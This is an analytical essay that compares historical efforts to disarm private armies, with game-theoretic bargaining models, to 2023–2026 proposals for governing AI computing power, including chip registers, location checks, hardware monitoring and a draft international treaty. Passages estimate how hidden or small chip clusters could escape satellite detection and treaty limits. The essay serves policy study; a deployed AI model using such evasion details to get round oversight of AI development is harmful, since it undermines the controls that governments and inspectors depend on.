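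Seven powers abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris in 1856. Britain agreed to stop seizing enemy goods on neutral ships, which smaller naval powers had long resented, in return for an end to a form of warfare that worked best against Britain. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, explained to Queen Victoria that Britain had the most merchant ships for privateers to attack and the largest navy, which could do the work of privateers. By March 1858, 42 of the 46 other states invited to join had done so. The United States refused because it had a small navy and wanted all private property at sea protected first.

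Mercenary service ended through national laws. In 1793 the French minister recruited Americans in Charleston, South Carolina, to attack British shipping. Britain protested, and the American government feared being dragged into the war between Britain and France. In 1794 Congress made it a crime to accept and exercise a foreign commission on American soil, or to prepare an attack there on a country at peace with the United States. Thomson counts 49 countries that passed permanent laws between 1794 and 1938 on their people's foreign military service.

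Her explanation fits the Company's loss of sovereignty better than its loss of the army. Lord Cornwallis, then governor-general, complained in 1786 that the Company's confused legal position complicated every negotiation with foreign nations. It ruled Bombay under the English crown, Madras by grant from Indian princes and Bengal by conquest, and in the Carnatic, in the south-east, it governed while a prince held the title. Parliament settled the question in 1813 by declaring British sovereignty, which France and the Netherlands accepted the next year. But the Company kept its army for another 44 years and lost it after its own soldiers rebelled, without any foreign government forcing the change.

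Thomson also says that her book does not explain how governments overcame the rich and powerful people who profited from private force. Governments often won over the trading companies by paying them. In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company, which claimed to govern much of what is now Canada, agreed to give up its territory for £300,000 and a twentieth of the land opened for settlement. It went on trading as an ordinary business.

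### Why the takeover took 85 years

Ministers had little reason to hurry to take over the Company's army. After 1784 they could direct its wars while India's revenues paid for them, and a transfer would have made them answerable for the army's cost and its mistakes. They also worried about patronage. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill by Charles James Fox that would have given control of India to commissioners named in Parliament. His opponents warned that whoever handed out thousands of Indian posts could buy a majority in the Commons. Leaving appointments with the Company's directors avoided that danger. The directors also defended their powers, and around 1830 they refused to let the king's army absorb even their European regiments.

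Parliament could wait because it had advantages that kings facing armed nobles lacked. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, in 1793, 1813 and 1833, and Parliament could attach new conditions each time. A French duke's land and name were not subject to renewal, though Louis XIV's three-year governorships had a similar effect. Parliament had another opening in 1773, when the Company was in debt and needed help more than ministers needed its consent.

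Parliament also knew what the army cost, whereas General Wade had to guess how many swords the Highland clans owned. In 1830 the Company told the House of Lords that it expected military reductions to save £387,684 in 1829–30, rising to £888,380 a year by 1832–33, according to British History Online's *Appendix 2 to the evidence of James C. Melvill esquire*. Enough accounts survive in parliamentary papers that the historian John Richards could reconstruct the Company's finances from about 1780 to 1859, in tables published as *The Finances of the East India Company in India, c. 1766-1859* (2011).

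The Company's owners were also easier to disarm than nobles because they had no followers. Condé could raise an army in 1651 from his lands, his relatives and his old regiments. A shareholder in London had never met the sepoys and could not have led them against Parliament.

The accounts were much less useful for judging whether the army would obey. A parliamentary committee of 1831–32 published a volume of evidence on the army, but Peers finds that it reached no conclusion about the loyalty of the Bengal sepoys. In 1833 one writer thought it useless to deny that the army had deteriorated. The government did not act on such warnings, and most of the Bengal regiments mutinied in 1857.

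## Explanations of why disarmament succeeds, 1919 to the 2020s

Parliament took over the East India Company's army without fighting the Company, while the Kangxi emperor's order to dissolve three armies in southern China started an eight-year war. Since Weber described in 1919 how princes expropriated their armed rivals, scholars have tried to explain why some rulers succeed and others do not. Many point to the ruler's growing advantage in soldiers, taxes and guns. Others emphasize what a ruler and his armed subjects gain by leaving each other alone. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, focuses on how fast power shifts, because a rival who expects to lose his power quickly may do better by fighting at once.

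### Soldiers, taxes and guns

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the German sociologist Norbert Elias gave an early explanation, which he called the monopoly mechanism. Many lords of similar strength compete for land, and nobody above them can stop it. The winners take the losers' land, which pays for more soldiers in the next round, so the number of competitors falls until one lord controls both the army and the taxes. From then on, taxes pay for the soldiers who enforce their collection. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a summary of Elias reproduced by Ellopos, writes that centralised monarchies grew stronger and brought the warring knights under control.

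Elias's claim fits Japan in the 1580s, where each lord who surrendered to Hideyoshi added men to the army that faced the next one. But it does not explain why Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa then left more than two hundred lords with armies of their own. In Poland the great families fought one another and the crown gained nothing; the eventual winners were Russia, Prussia and Austria. Elias's reasoning allows for this, since the winner need not be the local king. But a theory that fits both a king's victory and the disappearance of his kingdom gives little guidance about when disarmament will work.

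Tilly's explanation centres on war between rulers. A king fighting other kings needed money, and the officials and soldiers who collected it were also useful against rivals at home. With fewer rivals, he could collect more. Tilly took from the economic historian Frederic Lane the idea that force is cheaper to produce on a large scale. In his illustration, a prince spends 50 on keeping out enemies and controlling his subjects, collects 75 in taxes and keeps the difference. A lord who also charged people in the area for protection would take some of that 75 and make the prince spend more than 50.

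Tilly credited the Tudors with four campaigns against England's great lords, aimed at their bands of retainers, their fortresses, their habit of settling disputes by violence, and the cooperation of their tenants. He relied on the historian Lawrence Stone, who called the royal monopoly of violence the Tudors' greatest triumph. McKelvie's research makes the claim about retainers hard to accept, since Elizabeth's courts hardly prosecuted anyone for retaining and peers still raised regiments in 1642. Tilly's account fits France better. He wrote that Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the later 1620s and that it took another half-century to become real, which is about when Louis XIV gained control of the regiments. But Tilly built his argument on French history, so France is a poor test of it.

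Foreign war strengthened only some rulers. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) uses a model to explain why. As long as money matters little in war, the threat of invasion discourages rulers from building a stronger state. Once money decides wars, united countries invest in raising it and divided ones stop competing. Poland-Lithuania, where one deputy could block any new tax, fits the model's account of divided countries well. But a country may be united because its ruler has already disarmed the nobles, so the explanation works only if historians can measure how united the country was before disarmament.

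A simpler argument is that cannon were expensive and old castles could not withstand them, so only rulers with large revenues could compete. Tilly quotes an account of the German lands after the Thirty Years' War that lists the high cost of artillery as a cause, along with the razing of castles and the attraction of court life. The best evidence for this argument is the campaigns of 1523, when princes and the Swabian League battered the knights' castles.

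But the cost of siege equipment mattered long before cannon did. Firnhaber-Baker found that most lords in fourteenth-century Languedoc could not afford the siege equipment of a royal army, but they went on fighting each other because the king could not send an army to every quarrel. The richest subjects could buy or capture cannon. Condé's castle at Montrond held out for nearly a year, and the East India Company could buy any gun the king could. Artillery is probably a better explanation of why knights lost their independence before princes did than of how any prince was disarmed.

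### When armed subjects are useful

The economic historian Douglass North, with John Wallis and Barry Weingast, asked how societies keep order while several people have armies, and called the usual arrangement the natural state. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) describes it as a coalition of the people able to organise large-scale violence, who restrain its use. According to Hough and Grier, in *England*, a later book by North and his co-authors argues that these elites, including the military, keep everyone else out of politics and divide monopoly profits among themselves. Members keep the peace because a war would put their own share at risk.

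This suggests that a ruler can safely disarm a lord once the lord's privileges no longer depend on his soldiers. The French officers who served Louis XIV had pay, rank and favour that only the king could give. In China, by contrast, the emperor's order threatened both the princes' privileges and their armies. Condé fits this explanation less easily, because he had more privileges than almost any other subject and still rebelled after Mazarin had imprisoned him for a year. Privileges keep a lord loyal only while he trusts the ruler not to take them away.

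Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, argue that private castles supplied this trust in medieval Europe. In their model, each baron pledges his wealth and soldiers to the king in return for a share of the realm. If the king later cuts that share, the baron can rebel, but he can take back only what his castles protect. A king who cheats barons with strong castles therefore loses a lot, which gives him a reason to keep his word and them a reason to join him. When all the castles in the model are valuable enough, every baron joins without a fight. A king who pulled them all down would therefore remove the barons' reason to believe him.

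Desierto and Koyama add that these castles were never wholly private. Under a rule best documented in France, a lord possessed his castle but had to hand it over when his overlord had good reason to need it, such as an invasion.

Other researchers treat private castles as a sign of a weak state. Cappelen and Hariri (2022), in *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State*, measure a ruler's progress towards a monopoly on force by the share of castles the crown controlled. They report that the measure matches historians' accounts of Denmark, Sweden and England. Desierto and Koyama object that such accounts go back to clerics and royal lawyers who disliked private castles. One lawyer in 1668 called them "grains of sand and gall-stones in the bowels of the State". If Desierto and Koyama are right, agreement with these accounts is only weak evidence that the measure is accurate. The measure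 also records only who held the castles. In Tokugawa Japan most castles belonged to the lords, so the shogun would score badly, yet the lords did not fight one another for about 250 years.

Governments also tolerate private armies that help them stay in office. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) tested this idea on Colombia's paramilitaries, armed groups outside the state's control, with data from 1991 to 2006. In the model, such groups can influence elections and have their own views on policy. A politician who shares those views would lose votes by destroying the group, so he has less reason to try.

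The Colombian evidence broadly fits the model. Paramilitaries tended to last where they delivered votes to presidential candidates whose preferences were close to theirs, and the effect was larger where the candidate would otherwise have done badly. Votes in the legislature suggested an exchange of favours. In slides from a 2010 presentation, Acemoglu and colleagues describe the bargain as votes and friendly legislators in return for laws the paramilitaries wanted. Some other feature of those places could partly explain both the election results and the groups' survival, but the votes in the legislature make an exchange more plausible.

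Early modern rulers rarely needed votes, but some made similar calculations. Richelieu let Condé keep Montrond, Mary I licensed the earl of Northumberland's retainers, and George I gave Lord Lovat a Highland company. Within thirty years all three families had fought the crown. Each ruler judged the lord by his loyalty at the time, but the lord's local following outlasted that loyalty.

### The commitment problem

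War destroys things that both sides want. A crown and a noble who know roughly how likely each is to win could divide what they have in proportion to those chances and avoid the destruction, so any theory has to explain why they sometimes fight. Each side may misjudge the other's strength or hide its own, as General Wade found with hidden swords. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and Powell doubts that ignorance explains such long wars, because by then both sides know each other well.

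He puts more weight on the commitment problem. A ruler cannot credibly promise to treat a subject well after the subject has lost the power to resist, so the subject may fight while he still can. Powell (2006) sets out the general conditions. Two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure an expected share, but fighting destroys some of the stream, and their relative strength changes over time. If the change in strength is larger than the amount that peace would save, they cannot reach a peaceful bargain that both will keep.

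Suppose a crown and a noble divide 100 a year, perhaps the taxes of a province. War would permanently destroy 20 a year, and the winner would take all of the remaining 80. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so 100 next year is worth 90 to them now. A permanent income of 100 a year is therefore worth 1,000 today, and one of 80 a year is worth 800.

A noble with a 50 per cent chance of winning gets 400 on average by fighting, and so does the crown. If his strength never changed, the crown could keep the peace by paying him 40 a year, which is also worth 400.

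Suppose that his chance of winning would fall to 10 per cent at once if he let the crown go ahead. Fighting next year would then be worth only 80 to him, or 72 today. The crown can hand over all of this year's 100, but next year it will have no reason to give him more than he could get by fighting. The most it can offer is 172, which is less than fighting now is worth to him, so he fights. He would fight even if the king sincerely meant to be generous later, because he could not make the king keep his word.

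This calculation assumes that the crown makes all the offers and leaves the noble just enough to stop him fighting. Powell's general limit does not need that assumption. No matter how the two bargain next year, the crown will not accept less than the 720 it could expect from a war. That leaves the noble at most 280, which is worth 252 today. Adding this year's 100 gives 352, still less than 400.

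The crown can avoid war by going more slowly. If the noble's chance of winning is *p* this year and *q* next year, fighting now is worth 800*p* to him, and the chance to fight next year is worth 720*q* today. The crown must make up the difference:

payment needed this year = 800*p* − 720*q*

The payment cannot exceed 100, the total available. If his chance starts at 50 per cent, the crown can peacefully reduce it to no lower than about 42 per cent by next year.

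| Year | Noble's chance of winning | Value to him of fighting | Crown pays him | Crown keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | about 42% | 333 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | about 32% | 259 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | about 22% | 177 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | about 11% | 86 | 86 | 14 |
| 6 onwards | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The payments are worth exactly 400 to the noble in the first year, so he has no reason to fight. The crown gives up nearly everything for five years and then keeps the full 100 permanently. This arrangement is worth 600 to the crown today, compared with 400 from war.

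The crown would also end up with 600 if it left the noble armed and paid him 40 a year for ever, so the example shows how a crown can disarm a noble peacefully but doesn't explain why it would want to. Real rulers had reasons that the example leaves out, such as the danger that a child would inherit the throne while the nobles still had armies.

Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, models the ruler's motive more fully. In this model, the government always tries to monopolize force if it can weaken the opposition by lowering what the opposition would get from fighting. Whether it does so peacefully depends on "contingent spoils", the extra income that appears once people feel safe enough to trade and invest more. If these spoils are small, the government buys off the opposition and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can, but if they are large, it tries to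 win by force.

Changing the example shows how large spoils could have this effect. Suppose the province would produce 200 a year, instead of 100, once only one side had an army. War would still destroy a fifth, so the winner would get 160 a year, worth 1,600, and an even chance of winning would be worth 800 to each side. But until the noble is disarmed, the crown has only 100 a year to pay him. Buying him out would take sixteen years and be worth about 385 to the crown, compared with 800 for war. Expecting large gains from peace may therefore lead a ruler to start a war.

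### What breaks the result

The five-year plan works only under strict assumptions, and kings could seldom count on all of them. Both sides know the odds of winning a war and care only about income. War happens once and eliminates the loser. Neither side can borrow or find an ally, and the noble does not spend the payments he receives on soldiers. He can also see how fast he is losing strength, and can fight before the crown goes further than it said it would.

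If a bad harvest left the crown with 60 in a year when it had planned to pay 100, it would have to slow down or risk a war. Borrowing lets the crown move faster. To cut the noble's chance from 50 to 10 per cent in one year, the crown needs 328, so it must borrow 228. At the interest rate that matches the discount, about 11 per cent, the debt costs 25 a year, which the crown can easily pay out of its new income. Meiji Japan used credit in this way when it gave its warriors bonds, but there the warriors were the lenders. They had to trust the government to pay them, which brought back the commitment problem in a milder form.

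Money can also make a rival stronger. The Qing court's subsidies to Wu Sangui helped pay for the army that later fought the court. Powell raises a related doubt about his own theory, which needs a very large and sudden change in strength. A noble who saw his position slipping might buy more weapons and slow the decline. Powell admits that this requirement "may seem substantively suspect" in many settings.

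He also notes that existing models have only two sides. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) built a model with three, in which two may join forces against the third even though both foresee that they will later turn on each other. Satsuma and the other domains that overthrew the shogun behaved much like this. Nine years after their victory, the government they had created was fighting Satsuma's former warriors. Driscoll (2009) writes that most states since 1945 have dealt with armed uprisings in outlying regions by using force to split the rebels and then bringing some of them into the regime. The Kangxi emperor did something similar when he turned Geng Jingzhong against the other rebels.

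Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, also point out that the theory explains why a weakening side attacks, but not how the fighting solves the problem that caused it. In the worked example one side disappears, so nobody has to make promises afterwards. But most of the wars in this history ended with some of the losers alive and negotiating. Condé got a pardon and kept it, while Geng surrendered in 1676 on the promise of his title and the emperor executed him six years later.

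The theory has little statistical support where it matters most, in places with weak institutions, where losing power can mean losing an army. The best evidence Powell found comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature tend to limit what their opponents can do first, for instance by letting the governor veto single items in a budget. He accepts that this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions.

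### The cases compared

The table compares the earlier cases on the features these theories treat as important. "Force available" means the force the ruler could use against the people he wanted to disarm.

| Case | Main tool | Compensation | Speed | Force available | Possession, use and command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French knights, 989 to about 1100 | Oaths and excommunication | Forgiveness of sins | Decades | None, apart from Aimon's militia in 1038 | Kept possession and command; accepted some limits on use |
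| French lords, 1245 to 1363 | Royal bans, truces and courts | Pardons and settlements | Over a century, with reversals | Small, and dependent on nobles | Kept all three, but took more quarrels to royal officers |
| Franconian knights, 1523 | Demolition | None | One summer | The Swabian League's hired army | Lost castles and most freedom to feud |
| English lords, 1390 to 1628 | Statutes, fines and licences, then a militia | Offices and favour | Over two centuries | Mostly the lords' own men until the later 1500s | Kept many weapons; crown gained command of county forces |
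| Japanese farmers, from 1588 | Weapon collection, then punishment of whole villages | Promised religious benefits | Months for the swords, decades for the rest | The lords' armies | Lost many swords, kept many guns; villages fought much less |
| Japanese lords, 1585 to 1862 | Orders to make peace, hostages, castle limits | Confirmed lands | About thirty years | Armies of lords who had already submitted | Kept armies and daily command; lost use against one another |
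| Japanese lords and warriors, 1871 to 1877 | Buy-out | Private incomes and bonds | Lords at once, warriors over five years | 10,000 men from three domains, then conscripts | Lost all three; some warriors rebelled |
| French nobles, 1626 to 1690 | Demolition, then royal appointments | Pay, rank and careers | About sixty years | Weak until the 1660s, then very large | Lost many castles; led regiments under royal control |
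| Southern Chinese princes, 1673 to 1681 | Order to dissolve and move | Land that the court had still to find | Months | No strong army nearby at first | Lost all three after an eight-year war |
| Highland clans, 1716 to 1745 | Buying, then collecting weapons | Cash in 1716, forgiven rents in 1725 | About a year for each attempt | Garrisons and a few battalions | Lost some weapons; kept use and command |
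| Highland clans, from 1746 | Searches, occupation, abolition of chiefs' courts | Cash for chiefs and landowners who had not rebelled | About two years | An army that had just won | Lost most of all three |
| Polish magnates, 1717 to 1795 | None that worked | None | No progress until late in the century | At most 24,000 men on paper until 1788, when the Sejm voted for a larger army | Kept all three; some gave up troops late on |
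| East India Company, 1773 to 1858 | Charter conditions, then transfer | Guaranteed dividend | 85 years | Smaller than the Company's army for decades | Lost legal control of use in 1784, the rest in 1858 |

The southern Chinese princes fit Powell's theory closely, because Wu still had a large army when the emperor asked him to rely on a promise. The theory can also account for the Japanese lords of 1871, even though they gave up everything within months without fighting. Many were nearly bankrupt and the government had troops in the capital, so they had little strength left to lose, and the size of the loss matters more than the speed of the order. In the worked example, a crown can buy out a noble in a single year once his chance of winning is 12.5 per cent or less, because fighting is then worth no more than 100 to him.

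The East India Company fits Powell's model less well. Its shareholders could not fight Parliament, so under the model they should have received almost nothing, yet Parliament guaranteed their dividend. They had friends in Parliament and property rights that ministers did not want to violate openly. Governments sometimes pay compensation to remove a threat of force, but they also pay it for legal and political reasons.

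Paying for disarmament did little for a ruler who could not check what he was buying, as the Highland scheme of 1716 showed. Payment can also encourage others to take up arms. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) examines a modern choice between force and negotiation in the Congo. When the army stopped rebels from taxing villagers, the rebels plundered them instead. When the government negotiated, the rebels did not turn to plunder, but the talks damaged the government's legitimacy and new rebel groups formed.

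The ruler's own force seems to be the factor most consistently connected with the outcome. Rulers who ended up controlling the use and command of arms usually had, or raised during the struggle, an army that could beat the people they were disarming. Japan's government of 1871 is a partial exception, since its guard came from domains it was about to abolish. Possession mattered less, because the Tokugawa and Louis XIV both kept the peace while other people owned much of the equipment. Legitimacy may also matter. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, holds that governments can monopolise violence only if people regard them as at least partly legitimate. Louis XIII presented his edict on castles as an answer to his subjects' requests. But victory also makes a government look legitimate, so it is hard to tell from these cases which came first.

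### Selection bias

The table has thirteen rows and at least five features that might matter, so several explanations fit it equally well. The rows are not independent, since three come from Japan, three from France or its bishops, and two concern the same Highland clans within thirty years. Rulers also combined their tools, as the British government did in the Highlands after 1746, so nobody can separate the effects of each tool by comparing countries.

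The selection of cases is a bigger difficulty. Historians write about Hideyoshi and Richelieu partly because their states survived and became powerful. Kings who tried similar policies and lost their thrones left fewer records and attracted fewer books, and kings who never tried left almost nothing to study. A list of famous disarmaments therefore makes the tools of successful rulers look more effective than they were. Desierto and Koyama warn of a related habit among historians of treating the modern state as the natural end of the story and judging everything earlier by whether it led there.

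The choice of end date has the same effect. Tokugawa control of the lords looks like a success if judged in 1700 and a failure if judged in 1868. The Highland arms collection of 1725 would have looked like a success in 1740.

Rulers also chose when to act, which can bias the comparison in either direction. If they moved only against rivals they expected to beat, disarmament will look easier than it is. Zhukov (2016) found the reverse in Soviet records from the North Caucasus, where officials took weapons by force mainly in hard cases, when they had poor information and feared that harsher methods would turn the population against them. He finds that disarmament significantly reduced rebel violence, both immediately and in the long run, although a simple comparison of disarmed districts with the rest might suggest that it caused trouble. That is a better result than the Highland collections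 of 1716 and 1725 would suggest, but the Soviet state had far more power over its population than George I had over the clans.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. Cappelen and Hariri took their castles from national registries, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Castles* project page, so the data need not favour famous demolitions. Powell describes a study in which James Fearon and David Laitin randomly picked 30 of the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945 and examined each in detail. They found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed, usually for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. The table includes no rulers who lived beside armed nobles all their lives and never tried to disarm them, but a random draw of medieval and early modern rulers would include many.

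## Proposals to concentrate AI computing capacity, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who want governments to control advanced AI have mostly proposed doing so through compute, because officials can count it, as Parliament could count the East India Company's soldiers and costs. Their proposals range from laws that make companies publish safety plans to a draft treaty that would put every large group of AI chips under American and Chinese inspection. By December 2026, American lawmakers had enacted only the mildest of these proposals.

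### Why compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the compute, data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers need, and judged compute the easiest to govern. A big training run uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can notice it. A government can deny someone chips, but it can hardly deny them an algorithm that anyone can copy. Because chips have known speeds, officials can estimate what a company could train from the number it owns. Few firms make the chips. Nvidia then had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

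People and finished models are much harder to control. Nobody has a good measure of a researcher's skill, and civil liberties limit what a government may do to people because of what they know. A trained model is a file, and once someone publishes or steals it, copies can run on a few machines almost anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore argued that governments need some control over training, rather than waiting to regulate how people use the finished model. They disagreed among themselves about which controls would be wise, and warned that badly designed ones could concentrate power.

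The supply of chips is still concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. They conclude that governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it placed only 15 per cent in particular data centres. Epoch looked only for big sites, so a determined search would find many more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

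Small sites are hard to detect from outside. Researchers usually measure a site's size in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment stands out beside a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies have other sources, but a country could probably hide several thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a government tried hard to conceal them.

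### The designs compared

The proposals differ in whether they would take possession of the chips, control how they are used, or direct the work. The table gives their main terms and their status in the United States in early December 2026.

| Design | Possession of chips | Use | Command | What owners receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Company | Company, with duties to report | Company | Nothing | Law in California; New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027 |
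| Chip register and location checks | Company | Company, but officials know where the chips are | Company | Nothing | Proposed, though limits on chip exports exist |
| Growing government control | Company | Company, on the government's terms | Shifts towards government | Contracts, loans or guarantees | Some powers exist |
| National project | Government or its contractors | Government | Government | Contract payments or compensation | Proposed |
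| International project | Joint body | Member states | Member states | No agreed terms | Proposed |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Company, at a declared site | Inspectors must approve larger training runs | Company, for permitted work | Continued permitted use | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Company keeps chips but not banned models | Federal department sets limits | Company, for approved work | Nothing | Bill introduced |

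### Reporting and testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

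Officials will learn of most breaches from the companies themselves, from employees and, in Illinois, from auditors. In California and New York the state attorney general can then sue. None of the three laws limits how much compute a company may own or what it may train.

Two federal proposals would go a little further. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training. The bill treats publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, as a release. It also asks for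 a plan to monitor hardware and cloud services continuously, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Congress has not passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a House proposal, opens with a title on frontier AI governance but was only a discussion draft in June.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register would give every advanced chip a number and record its movements from factory to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register. An official could check a chip's location remotely by having a server at a known place send it a coded message. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

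Chips could also report how much work they do. The H100 already counts its operations, memory traffic and power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and extra circuits could cap these at a level set by a licence. A more ambitious design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors every instruction. Most proposals still need inspectors, because owners physically control the chips and could refuse a software update that added such checks.

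The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has no general register of chips at home. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan Senate bill on verified exports, went to the banking committee on 30 April 2026 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Customs and export officials can punish smugglers only after they notice that a chip is missing.

### Government control without ownership

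A government can also gradually gain control of a company's work through contracts, loans, board seats and approval of training runs. In 2008 a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. Shareholders kept their shares, which had lost most of their value.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who used to work on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines how the government might take control of an AI company. jhallard wrote the post after the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. In the story, the government first demands access to an existing model, then a new version that refuses fewer requests. Senior researchers leave, investors become nervous, and the government guarantees the company's loans in return for board seats and regular reports. By the end, the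 government controls the company, which has fallen behind its competitors.

The story is fiction, so it cannot show how likely any of this is, but it illustrates a weakness in taking compute alone. By jhallard's estimate, a government that seized a working data centre could hand it to a more cooperative company within weeks, if that company had people able to run it. Under such arrangements, officials inside the company would detect most breaches, and the government could enforce its terms as customer and lender. The owners would get money and still own the chips.

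### National and international projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take over the most advanced AI research by about 2026 to 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would build an enormous computing cluster for them. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but thought the government might work through contracts or a joint venture with AI companies, paying them while it directed the work.

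A national project would not by itself stop anyone else from training a powerful model. The government would still have to find and restrict private clusters, and it would have no authority over those abroad. No American law has created such a project.

An international project would try to deal with foreign competitors by including them. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Sastry and colleagues' policy options included a joint AI "megaproject" and a rule that several parties must agree before a risky training run begins. Neither proposal settles what private owners would receive for the chips or staff they gave up.

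### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed plan for concentrating chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft articles of a treaty led by the United States and China. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one would consolidate chips in monitored sites.

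MIRI's proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for strong models in mid-2025, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Other proposals are far looser, and two would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

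Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Governments would register the chips, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

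Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, someone with a cluster of that size, just small enough to escape monitoring, could download a strong model for free and break the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could complete a banned 10²⁴ run in roughly 28 hours.

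Better algorithms would make a fixed chip limit less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI. Governments would watch for such research through interviews and whistleblowers, which would intrude on researchers far more than a register of chips would.

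The draft also relied on a view from August 2025, now outdated, that existing models could not obviously speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people ran finished models. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Inspectors would now need to check what existing models were working on, which the draft calls much harder.

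An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto a decision. Each would use its own satellites and spies to watch the other. If another country pursued a dangerous project, the members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project. The council could do little if one of its two members broke the rules.

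Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. The authors suggest that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires fair compensation. But the article on consolidation specifies no payment for a company that keeps its chips and loses the right to train frontier models on them, although that right may be worth more than the hardware.

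Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest reaching one in stages. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

### The superintelligence bill and the November lawsuit

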